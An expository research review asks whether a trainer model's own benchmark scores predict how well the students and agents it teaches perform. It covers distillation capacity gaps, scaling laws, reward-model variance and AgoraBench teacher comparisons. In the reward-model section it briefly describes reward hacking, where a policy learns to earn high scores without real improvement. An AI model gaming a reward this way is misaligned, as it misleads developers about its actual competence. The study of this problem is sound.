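# Testing whether a trainer model's competence carries over to the models and agents it teaches

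## What is tested and what is inferred

Language models increasingly learn from practice problems, worked solutions and instructions that other language models wrote. Some models now manage another model's entire training. People choosing a model for this work tend to look at its own test scores, assuming that a model that is good at a task will also be good at teaching it.

Mathematics gives a simple case. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, handed GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of the time, 10,000 maths problems and had it write a solution to each. They trained a much smaller model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on the results and then set it two standard maths tests, GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4o was plainly competent: it averaged 80.9 over six benchmarks, those two included. Someone who knew only that much might reason like this:

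1. The trainer passed the test.
2. The recipient learned from what the trainer wrote.
3. So the recipient will be competent too.

Step 1 rests on a measurement. Step 3 is about a different model, which nobody has measured yet. It may be a good bet all the same, but the experiment also shows how far the bet can miss. Kim and colleagues repeated the exercise with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 80.5 on the six benchmarks, practically level with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's student made 46.7% of the progress that Meta's own training had achieved from the same starting model. Claude's student made 29.0%. (The six benchmarks also cover coding and instruction following, so the two may have been less evenly matched in mathematics alone.)

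Those percentages are values of performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's gain as a percentage of the gain that a reference training process achieved from the same base model:

PGR = 100 × (student's score − base model's score) / (reference model's score − base model's score)

Suppose the base model scores 20 on a test, Meta's finished version 80 and the student 50. The student has closed half the gap, so its PGR is 50%. A value above 100% means the student scored higher than Meta's version, and a negative value means it scored lower than the base model. The base model cannot handle the questions without solved examples, so the researchers showed it a few first. They gave the trained models none, so a student's PGR is positive only if it outscores a base model that had this help.

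In this report, a trainer is a model that produces training data, instructions or training runs for others. A student is a model whose weights change through training on a trainer's output, and that trainer is its teacher. A recipient is any student, other agent (a model that works through a task with tools) or person that receives a trainer's output. Verified competence is the trainer's own measured score on the task it is to teach. Transfer is the change that the trainer's output causes in a recipient's score, compared with the same recipient without that output.

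### Three routes from trainer to recipient

A teacher can pass competence to a recipient by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) did this with OpenAI models as teachers and students of seven or eight billion parameters. It used supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. The student assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the teacher's answer, given the question and the preceding tokens. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, which makes answers like the teacher's more likely. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions is one form of distillation, which trains a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. In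 on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores its tokens.

Instructions change only the recipient's context, the text it sees while working, and not its weights. Lessons in conversation work the same way when the pupil is a model. A skill file is a set of written procedures that an agent loads into its context before a task. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied skill files that were validated on a strong model and then given to a weaker, cheaper one. The weak agent benefits less from the same file, and sometimes does worse than with no file. They hypothesize that the strong agent adds steps the file leaves out, such as inspecting the input or checking the result, while the weak agent skips them. If so, a file can pass every test on a strong model and still be incomplete.

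The remaining route is to put an agent in charge of a whole training run. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor, then scores the resulting model. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at writing Python functions. It searched the web for a public set of coding examples, wrote a training script and launched it on about 203,000 examples, far too many for the time available. After the run timed out, it cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file and finished with a round on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%.

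The agent influences its student on this route largely through decisions about data, quantity and time. Its skill at Python helps it write the training script, but the student need not be trained on any of the agent's own solutions. A high Python score for the agent is therefore weaker evidence about its student than a high maths score is for a model that writes the maths solutions its student learns from.

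### Four questions that often run together

Someone who claims that a trainer "works" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

| Question | Test that answers it |
|---|---|
| Can the trainer do the task? | A benchmark run on the trainer |
| Is its output correct? | A check of the solutions, data or instructions themselves, by answer key, expert or judge model |
| Does the recipient improve? | The same benchmark run on the recipient, with and without the trainer's output |
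| Does the recipient pick up anything else? | Tests of the recipient on things that nobody meant to teach, again with and without the trainer's output |

A trainer that can do a task may still produce poor material for teaching it. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four whole numbers. Kessler and colleagues found that students did slightly worse at this game when the teacher both invented and solved puzzles than when it only supplied solutions. They attributed this to the lower quality of some of the invented puzzles.

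On-policy distillation also limits what can be inferred from the trainer's score, because the teacher has to judge text that a student began, mistakes included. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) reports that, for reasoning in several languages, the teacher reached the right answer from a student's opening less often as the opening got longer. An ordinary benchmark does not measure this ability, because the teacher writes the whole answer itself.

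Correct output is not automatically useful for teaching. Kessler and colleagues trained some students on the original answers in their datasets and others on the teacher's answers to the same questions. The teacher's answers produced clearly better students. Greater accuracy cannot be the reason, because the original answers were the answer key. The researchers think the reason is probably the formatting and step-by-step reasoning in the teacher's answers.

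The evidence is mixed on whether a more competent trainer improves its recipients more. *ForkLeft* (2026) tested distillation into language models of another design, and every step up in teacher strength raised the gain for both sizes of student. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found the same pattern in particle physics, where all 30 students improved and stronger teachers gave larger gains. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), however, teachers with 235 and 671 billion parameters often helped their students less than one with 32 billion. Researchers use the term "capacity gap" for the finding that, beyond some point, a stronger teacher yields a weaker student of a given size.

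*Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of small models from Mistral, reports both results. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a smaller teacher worked better than a much stronger one, but in the later stages the stronger line of teachers helped more. So a stronger trainer implies a better student in some set-ups but not in others, and we can't tell which from the trainer's score alone.

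Measuring the recipient directly avoids this problem, though the result depends on what counts as "without the trainer's output". In *TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model holds a conversation of up to 30 turns with a student model about topics from the Chinese college entrance exam. The teacher never sees the test questions. The best teacher raised the student's maths accuracy by 7.63 points, but a student that saw only the list of topics gained 4.37 points over one that had neither the list nor the teaching. If both gains start from the same baseline, as the comparison implies, the conversation added a little over three points.

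In two studies, part of what looks like new competence may be greater reliability at problems the student could already sometimes solve. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), a study of on-policy distillation, compares how often a student solves a problem in one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in dozens of attempts. Distillation raised every student's average one-attempt rate, but that rate did not exceed what the untrained student could reach with many attempts on any benchmark. Li and colleagues likewise found larger gains on single attempts than when the student had up to 64.

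A gain also has to be larger than the differences that chance produces between runs. Repeating a run with new seeds (random starting values) shows how large those differences are. Rank and colleagues ran their leading agents three times each. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 17.1% with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, which is larger than the gap between it and most of the agents that ranked above it.

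A student that learns maths from a teacher's solutions also trains on the teacher's phrasing and habits, and perhaps on its biases, but a maths test would not measure any of these. Kim and colleagues measured maths, coding and instruction following, and left possible effects on bias, safety and the robustness of aligned behaviour to future work. Such effects are hard to test for because the tester has to guess in advance what to look for.

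### Cascade evaluation

A cascade evaluation tests both the trainer model and a sample of the models and agents it teaches. The name comes from cascade training, or "training of trainers", in which experts train people who go on to train others. Gask, Coupe and Green (2019), in *An evaluation of the implementation of cascade training for suicide prevention*, trace its first reported use to industrial instruction in the Second World War, and mention the familiar worry that the message is diluted at each level.

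Human training programmes invite the same inference as models do. *Training of the trainer for health professionals* (Başer, Küçük and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty doctors averaged 88.4% on a test after a two-day course, but the researchers say they did not measure how well the doctors teach. *A multi-phase structured cascade model for mass training of community healthcare workers* describes a breast examination programme that also tested the learners, giving six trainers and the fifteen health workers they taught the same assessment.

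AI researchers mostly run this kind of test under other names. Li and colleagues study teaching effectiveness, Kim and colleagues data generation ability, and Rank and colleagues automated post-training, but all three score a trainer by how its recipients perform after training. Their samples are small. Li and colleagues use one student model, as do Kim and colleagues, who list this as a limitation. Rank and colleagues use four base models.

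Results from a single recipient may not hold for others, because recipients differ widely in how much they gain from the same material. In *SkillsBench* (2026), one collection of curated skill files raised scores across 87 tasks by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but the gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points depending on the set-up of the agent that loaded them.

### Cascades in the AI supply chain

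"Cascade" has other meanings in AI. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), it means a queue of models in which the most cautious one gets the question first and the next one gets it only if the first abstains. The models do not teach each other.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, a paper by Neumann and Singh for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, is more closely related to this topic. It is about the AI supply chain, the set of components and organisations that together deliver a working product. One company may provide the model, another may host it, a third may add safety filters and a customer database, and users may add their own settings. Neumann and Singh use "cascade" to mean the process by which these components affect one another and those effects accumulate.

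They illustrate it with an imaginary mental health chatbot at a company. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combination as a crisis. A language model then receives the crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply, and a formal report is filed. A passing remark has become a high-priority case, even though every component may have worked as its makers intended.

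Neumann and Singh describe two kinds of cascade in such chains. In a component cascade, behaviour compounds as one part feeds another. For example, a retrieval system adds information, a system prompt changes how the model handles it, and a filter removes some of the result. A stakeholder cascade involves the people and firms behind the parts. Each typically sees and controls only its own portion, so when something goes wrong it can be hard to establish who contributed what or who should repair it. Neumann and Singh criticise current audits for testing either the model alone or the finished application as a black box. Testing the model alone misses effects that arise only in combination, while testing the application may reveal a bad outcome but not its cause. Agents make auditing harder because they can choose tools during a task and so assemble a new chain each time. The argument is conceptual,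 and the chatbot example shows only how a cascade could happen, not how often one does.

Cascade evaluation and supply-chain auditing overlap at one point. Neumann and Singh count fine-tuning among the changes that shape a model's behaviour along a supply chain, so a teacher and its students can form part of one. But a cascade evaluation keeps everything else fixed and measures what difference the trainer's output made to its recipients, while a supply-chain audit has to test the parts running together. A teacher's students could all score well on their own and still behave badly once connected to a memory, a filter and a customer database.

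## Theory and scaling laws on why a better model can teach worse

Researchers first found the capacity gap in image models and later in language models. There is now a fair amount of theory about why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student, and a formula for the point at which strengthening the teacher starts to make the student worse. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for simply choosing a teacher.

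### What a small student can imitate

In distillation on probabilities, the student has to reproduce the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. For example, both might read a medical report that breaks off after "The doctor prescribed". A mediocre teacher predicts only that a drug name comes next, so it spreads its probability over a dozen common drugs, which a small student can easily copy. A much better teacher connects a blood test on the first page with an allergy on the second and puts 95% on a single drug.

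To match the better teacher, the student would have to make the same connection. If it has too few parameters or too little training to do so, it can't distinguish reports that the teacher distinguishes. The best it can do is learn an average of the teacher's answers to them.

This explains why a student's gains should level off, but it's less obvious why they should reverse. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that the mismatch between the student's probabilities and the teacher's grew as the teacher improved, until the student could no longer benefit from a better teacher. They also reproduced the reversal in two much simpler settings, a standard curve-fitting method called kernel regression and a small network trained on an artificial problem. Earlier studies they cite suggest that students amplify a teacher's small errors or exaggerate its confidence.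 These findings don't settle why the reversal happens, and researchers don't fully agree on why distillation works at all.

When the student trains on solutions that the teacher wrote out, their length may be the bigger obstacle. A student that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, but sixty steps only about 30% of the time. A strong model can reason at length because it catches some of its own mistakes along the way. A weak student may learn to write long solutions without learning to catch its mistakes.

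### An early rule about size

If the best teacher is neither the weakest nor the strongest, finding it could mean distilling from every candidate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, looked for a way to avoid this. They used small GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They made each student by pruning a teacher (removing the parts that contribute least), then distilled the teacher into it. The best teacher was about 2.5 times as large as the student, whatever the student's size. The relationship between their sizes was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.9957).

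A later experiment used larger models. Meta's LLaMA2 with 13 billion parameters outscores the 7-billion version on DROP, a reading test, by 43.4 to 31.6. Yet the 3-billion student made from the larger model scored 18.9 on DROP, while the one made from the smaller model scored 22.5. The order was also reversed on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but both students scored so close to the 25% expected from guessing that the difference means little.

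The pruning complicates this comparison. A 3-billion-parameter student keeps less than a quarter of a 13-billion-parameter teacher but over two fifths of a 7-billion-parameter one, so the larger teacher's student also started with more damage to repair. The figure of 2.5 may not apply to distillation that starts from a separately trained student, as it usually does.

### A law for the student's loss

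Busbridge and colleagues replaced the rule about size with a more general law. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, with some teachers smaller than their students. They measured each model by its loss (cross-entropy), the same average negative log probability that fine-tuning lowers, but taken over ordinary text that the model has not seen. A lower loss is better. The fitted law is:

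Lₛ = Lₜ + (1 / Lₜ^c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁ × L̃ₛ))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A / Nₛ^α + B / Dₛ^β)^γ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Lₛ | The student's loss after distillation |
| Lₜ | The teacher's loss |
| L̃ₛ | The loss the same student would have reached on the same number of tokens of ordinary text, with no teacher |
| Nₛ | The number of parameters in the student |
| Dₛ | The number of tokens the student is distilled on |
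| A, B, α, β, γ | Positive constants that set how much a larger student or more tokens help |
| c₀, c₁ | Positive constants that set how quickly imitation gets harder as the teacher improves |
| d₁ | The ratio of Lₜ to L̃ₛ around which the curve passes from one regime to the other |
| f₁ | A positive constant that sets how abrupt that passage is |

The formula adds the teacher's own loss to the student's shortfall relative to the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher. The factors in the middle grow as the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher lowers the first part of the sum but raises the second.

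A hypothetical example shows how this produces a U-shaped curve. Suppose three teachers have losses of 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2, and the same student's loss exceeds theirs by 0.02, 0.10 and 0.45 respectively. The student's loss is then 2.82 with the weakest teacher, 2.60 with the middle one and 2.65 with the strongest. The student's loss is lowest where a small improvement in the teacher widens the gap between them by as much as it reduces the teacher's loss.

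A larger student has a smaller shortfall, so it reaches its lowest loss with a better teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of distillation tokens, the best teacher's loss falls as a power law as the student grows. The best teacher therefore depends on which student it is for and how long that student will train.

In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, the teacher's size and the amount of text it had trained on affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly were equally good if their losses were equal. This explains why the 2023 rule about teacher size worked as well as it did. If every teacher trains on the amount of text that makes the best use of its computing budget, its size determines its loss, so a rule about size can stand in for a rule about loss. The result also fits an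 older finding they cite, that stopping a teacher's training early, which changes its loss but not its size, can ease the capacity gap.

Here the teacher's test score is the only thing about the teacher that affects the student's result, and it predicts that result to within about 1%. Yet choosing the trainer with the highest score would still be a mistake for any student that learns better from a lower-scoring one.

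Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training on text, without a teacher. With a modest number of tokens, a student learned more from a good teacher than from ordinary training. With enough tokens or compute, ordinary training always caught up, and it beat distillation unless the teacher was the ideal choice. When they counted the compute used to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training was better at every compute budget they considered.

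The law always predicts that the student will do worse than its teacher, because every factor in the shortfall is positive, yet Busbridge and colleagues saw some students overtake their teachers. They also tested only distillation on the teacher's full probabilities. Many developers instead train students on text that the teacher has written, often because a company that sells access to a model does not reveal its probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for this method but did not check. The web text they used was also poorly suited to measuring reasoning.

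### Small students and strong reasoners

Zhang and colleagues had suggested that the capacity gap might matter less when students see only the teacher's text, because text carries much less information than probabilities. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) still found a similar effect in students trained only on text.

They gave 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset to several teachers and trained ten students on the worked solutions. Each comparison between two teachers used only problems that both had solved. The first compared long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, which often revisits earlier steps, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both models have 32 billion parameters. The second compared a teacher with 72 billion parameters to one with 3 billion. The table shows how the choice of teacher changed each student's average score,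 in points, over five maths tests.

| Student | Long solutions minus short | Large teacher minus small |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

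Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap and put the threshold at about 3 billion parameters. The first column fits that threshold, since every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, but the second doesn't, because both 3-billion students did slightly better with the large teacher. Some of the differences are also tiny. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 questions, and all five count equally, so one question on the 30-question test moves a student's average by two thirds of a point.

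A 1.5-billion-parameter student that specialised in maths showed a smaller gap than a general one of the same size, which suggests that missing knowledge is part of the problem. Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, generally showed a larger gap. The tokens whose ranking shifted most in training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". In one example, a small student trained on long solutions kept repeating its reasoning and never stopped.

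As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose mixing long and short solutions in a ratio of one to four, or mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same ratio. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 with the first mixture, against 40.3 with long solutions alone and 43.4 with short ones alone. With the second, it averaged 45.8, against 39.7 with the large teacher alone and 39.4 with the small one alone. More than half of the second mixture's gain over the large teacher comes from six more correct answers on the two shortest tests, but the student also gained 8.3 points on the 5,000-question MATH test.

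### How much the gap matters in practice

Li and colleagues compared their students with one another but not with the same models before distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the experiment on the Qwen students with the published data and settings and added that baseline. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the original comparisons largely showed which teacher harmed the student less.

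This also casts doubt on the mixing remedy. The published code used a larger batch for the mixtures, so a student trained on a mixture received only a tenth as many weight updates as the others. When training harms a student, fewer updates do less harm. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave every method the same batch size, training on the large teacher's solutions alone worked as well as the mixture or better. However, they tested this on a 7-billion-parameter student, while Li and colleagues had reported the remedy for 3-billion-parameter students.

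Kajitsuka and colleagues then designed a test closer to the choice a developer faces. They made three changes:

- They picked 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average, so that there was something to teach.
- Each teacher kept every problem it had solved. Li and colleagues had thrown away the problems that only one teacher could solve, which removes part of a strong teacher's advantage.
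- Every student was smaller than its teacher, since the usual aim of distillation is a cheaper model.

They looked for tasks where the less capable teacher produces the better student at the smallest sizes, and its lead fades or reverses as students grow. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation helped consistently on 11 tasks, and the pattern appeared on 8 of them. On a puzzle about when an event took place, the smallest student scored 78 with the smaller teacher and 62 with the larger one, but students of 3 and 7 billion parameters did equally well with either. The pattern appeared on only 2 of 10 tasks with teachers that wrote short and long solutions, and on 1 of 5 with two of Google's Gemma models as teachers.

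So the gap that mostly disappeared was the one between short and long solutions, which had looked larger in the maths experiments. Averaged over the 15 tasks, even the half-billion-parameter student scored higher with long solutions (49.1) than with short ones (46.9). But the long solutions may have been shorter here than in the maths experiments. After training on them, the 3-billion-parameter student wrote about 450 tokens per answer to these puzzles, compared with nearly 3,400 for the maths problems. The new result therefore doesn't rule out that very long solutions overwhelm small students.

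Kajitsuka and colleagues advise developers to check first that distillation helps at all, and then to choose the stronger teacher if the candidates differ a lot. The second recommendation rests mainly on two tasks, one of which is completing a string of brackets. On that task, the large teacher solved 90 of the practice puzzles and the small one 49, and their 1.5-billion-parameter students scored 49 and 14. When the researchers kept only the 44 puzzles that both teachers had solved, both students scored 12. The stronger teacher helped more because it supplied more correct solutions, and its explanations seem to have been no better for teaching. Correct solutions were scarce because each task had at most 150 practice problems. A developer with plenty of problems could give a weaker teacher more of them, and the advantage might shrink.

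Across all 15 tasks, the large teacher averaged about 89 and the small one about 81, but their students averaged 68.0 and 67.5. The re-examination found that the capacity gap can occur, mostly with the smallest students, but more often a clearly better teacher made very little difference. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task. The researchers repeated four tasks with three seeds each, but they chose tasks where the gap had not appeared or distillation had not reliably helped, so the eight cases that did show the gap have not been repeated.

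### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A teacher can also fail for reasons unrelated to the student's size. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's preferences to score a language model's outputs. Training then makes the language model, called the policy, more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks correctly, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proved that this measure can be misleading.

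Training makes an output more likely when its score is above the policy's current average and less likely when it is below. If the policy's likely outputs all have nearly the same score, training barely changes their probabilities, even if the scores rank them perfectly. Reward variance measures the spread of the scores as the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's average score, with likely outputs counting for more.

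If a policy produces only two outputs, each half the time, and their scores differ by d, the average score is halfway between them. Each score is therefore d/2 from the average, so the variance is (d/2)² = d²/4.

- If the scores differ by 0.01, the variance is 0.0001 / 4 = 0.000025.
- If the scores differ by 1, the variance is 1 / 4 = 0.25.

Two reward models can prefer the same output, and so be equally accurate, while one's rewards have 10,000 times the variance of the other's. Razin and colleagues proved that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. With everything else equal, the minimum time for the reward model with the lower variance is therefore about 22 (the cube root of 10,000) times longer, and the actual time can exceed that minimum.

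Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the problem in the example, but Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. Even then, a reward model can separate some outputs well but give similar scores to the ones this policy tends to write.

They also proved two stronger results for a simplified kind of policy that has a separate adjustable number for every output. First, a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. Second, which of two reward models teaches better can depend on the policy, so a score that leaves out the policy cannot always rank them correctly.

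They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's outputs correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the existing model's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The policy improved markedly more slowly with the sixth than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the existing model's original scores.

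Over the first pass, the correlation with real improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The second figure is negative partly because the researchers built the sixth model to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy still matters because a policy trained long enough on an inaccurate reward model learns to earn high scores without getting better, a failure called reward hacking. When Razin and colleagues tried four publicly available reward models on several policies, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the real improvement did not match those gains. The best of the four varied from policy to policy.

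Accuracy alone can also be enough if people use the reward model for best-of-N sampling instead of training. In this method, the language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Only the order of the scores matters, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Their proofs about accurate but slow teachers construct a reward model and a policy as a counterexample to the rule that a more accurate teacher always trains a better student in the time available. One counterexample is enough to refute the rule, but it doesn't show how common such pairs are among the models people use. The distillation law comes closer because it predicts a particular student's loss, but Busbridge and colleagues first had to fit its constants to a large number of trained students. To find out how often a better model is a worse teacher, researchers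 have to give the same students to many different teachers and count the cases.

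## Controlled experiments that change only the teacher

A fair comparison of teachers keeps the student, the amount of data, the instructions and the final test the same. Early work on synthetic training data seldom did this because it was usually meant to show that a new method worked. In December 2024, Kim and colleagues published AgoraBench, a benchmark for comparing teachers under fixed conditions. Their maths comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one of its nine settings.

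### Six teachers and three jobs

The other four teachers in AgoraBench are GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405, 70 and 8 billion parameters. All six did three jobs in each of three subjects (maths, coding and following instructions):

- Inventing: the teacher sees a few sample problems and writes new ones, with solutions.
- Answering: the teacher gets a problem and writes only the response.
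- Revising: the teacher gets a problem with its response and improves either or both, for instance by making the problem harder.

For each job and subject, every teacher produced 10,000 examples from the same prompt and the same starting material. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each set, keeping every example, including those with mistakes. This produced 54 students, and they trained another 45 to test other prompts and larger sets. The table gives each student's PGR, with teachers ordered by their own test scores.

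| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Llama 405B | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own average score | 80.9 | 80.5 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 50.2 |
| Inventing, maths | 20.6 | 8.9 | 16.1 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Inventing, coding | 73.6 | 23.4 | 41.9 | 12.6 | 58.7 | 55.7 |
| Inventing, instructions | 46.1 | 40.1 | 18.0 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Answering, maths | 46.7 | 29.0 | 48.1 | 31.7 | 23.0 | 27.6 |
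| Answering, coding | 28.5 | 44.5 | 18.9 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| Answering, instructions | 30.3 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Revising, maths | 21.9 | 15.7 | 17.8 | −11.8 | −21.8 | −1.7 |
| Revising, coding | −8.8 | 16.1 | −11.2 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 15.4 |
| Revising, instructions | 7.1 | 21.8 | 9.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Average PGR | 29.5 | 23.6 | 19.2 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 15.9 |

GPT-4o had the best student in five of the nine settings, Claude in three and GPT-4o mini in one. GPT-4o and Claude were the two strongest teachers, so these results fit the assumption that stronger models teach better fairly well. The assumption fits the weaker teachers poorly. The largest Llama model scored 25 points higher than the smallest on the tests, yet its students recovered less on average.

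The most surprising result came when the teachers invented coding problems. Claude had the highest coding score, solving about 91% of the problems on the two coding tests, but its student recovered only 23.4% of the gain from Meta's training. Llama 8B solved 69%, and its student recovered 55.7%.

How far should we trust a gap like that? PGR can make small differences look large. If the base model scores 40 on a test and Meta's version 60, each point that the student gains adds five percentage points to its PGR. If Meta's version had scored only 45, each point would add twenty. Kim and colleagues also trained each student with a single seed, so nobody knows how much two students of the same teacher would have differed. (The solved examples that only the base model saw are less of a worry here. They lower every student's PGR, and may account for some of the negative values, but on any one test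 they can't change the order of the teachers.)

The extra students provide an indirect check. Kim and colleagues had developed their main prompts over at least two hours of trial and error. They also gave the three cheapest teachers two alternative prompts, one that a colleague wrote in under ten minutes and one that required output in JSON, a rigid data format.

| Inventing coding problems | GPT-4o mini | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
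|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 41.9 | 58.7 | 55.7 |
| Quick prompt | 36.8 | 46.8 | 43.6 |
| JSON prompt | 20.5 | 33.5 | 31.4 |

Although GPT-4o mini is a much better programmer than Llama 8B, its student came last under all three prompts, which is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. But changing the prompt also lowered the score of Llama 70B's student by 25 points, more than most changes of teacher did. The result of a comparison that changes only the teacher therefore still depends on the prompt the teachers share.

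It isn't clear why Llama 8B did so well. It is Meta's post-trained version of the base model it was teaching, so its code may resemble what the student already tends to write. But Llama 405B is from the same family, and its student did worst in this setting. Claude wrote the hardest problems, according to GPT-4o's ratings, and some of them may not have helped much on the tests. Difficulty can't explain Llama 405B's result, though, since its problems were about as hard as Llama 8B's.

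In the inventing settings, the students also trained on the human-written sample problems, which makes the teachers harder to compare. Coding had 874 of these problems, but maths had 14,856, more than the teacher contributed. All six maths students therefore shared well over half of their training data, which may be one reason their results are so close together.

### What six teachers can show about a correlation

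Kim and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to solve problems is not strongly correlated with its ability to generate data. Their averages suggest a more cautious reading. Ranking the six teachers by test score and by average PGR gives the same order, except that Llama 405B and Llama 8B swap places. The rank correlation is 0.77 (1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation and −1 opposite rankings). The linear correlation, which also depends on the distances between scores, is 0.50.

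Neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, but with only six teachers, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and a linear one about 0.81. The 95% confidence interval for the linear correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, so the true relation could plausibly be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive. The result is weak evidence for a correlation and even weaker evidence against one.

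The headline finding also depends heavily on the students of one teacher, Llama 8B. Its test score is almost 20 points below the next lowest, but its PGR is in the middle of the pack. Without it, the linear correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.81. There is no good reason to leave it out, though, because a cheap model that teaches better than its score suggests is what the benchmark was meant to find.

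Kim and colleagues also ran the regression on all 54 results at once, and test scores explained less than a tenth of the variation. This regression has 54 data points instead of six, but most of the differences among them are unrelated to the teacher's ability. For example, the average PGR was 44% for inventing coding problems and 3% for revising maths problems. A single line fitted across all the settings counts that difference as variation that the teacher's test score failed to predict.

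The results are more informative when the three jobs are separated. When the teachers only answered problems, the average PGRs were 35.2 for GPT-4o, 28.8 for Claude, 26.9 for GPT-4o mini, 24.0 for Llama 405B, 21.5 for Llama 70B and 19.4 for Llama 8B, the same order as their test scores. The rank correlation between PGR and test score is 0.6 for both inventing and revising.

Six models can be ranked in 720 different orders, so a perfect match is unlikely to be pure luck, even allowing for the three jobs examined. The order is messier within single subjects (GPT-4o mini came last at answering coding problems), so some luck was surely involved in the averages lining up so neatly. Still, the pattern makes sense, because benchmarks measure how well a model answers a given problem, and it takes different skills to write ten thousand varied problems at a useful level or to spot what is wrong with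 somebody else's.

Comparing teachers at equal quantities ignores their difference in price. GPT-4o mini cost a seventeenth as much as GPT-4o, so 10,000 examples from GPT-4o cost 3.4 times as much as 50,000 from GPT-4o mini. In maths and instruction following, students trained on the larger, cheaper batch did better. In coding, the larger batch from Llama 8B also produced better students than the smaller one from GPT-4o. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore sometimes train a better student by buying more examples from a weaker teacher.

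### Ten teachers in six languages

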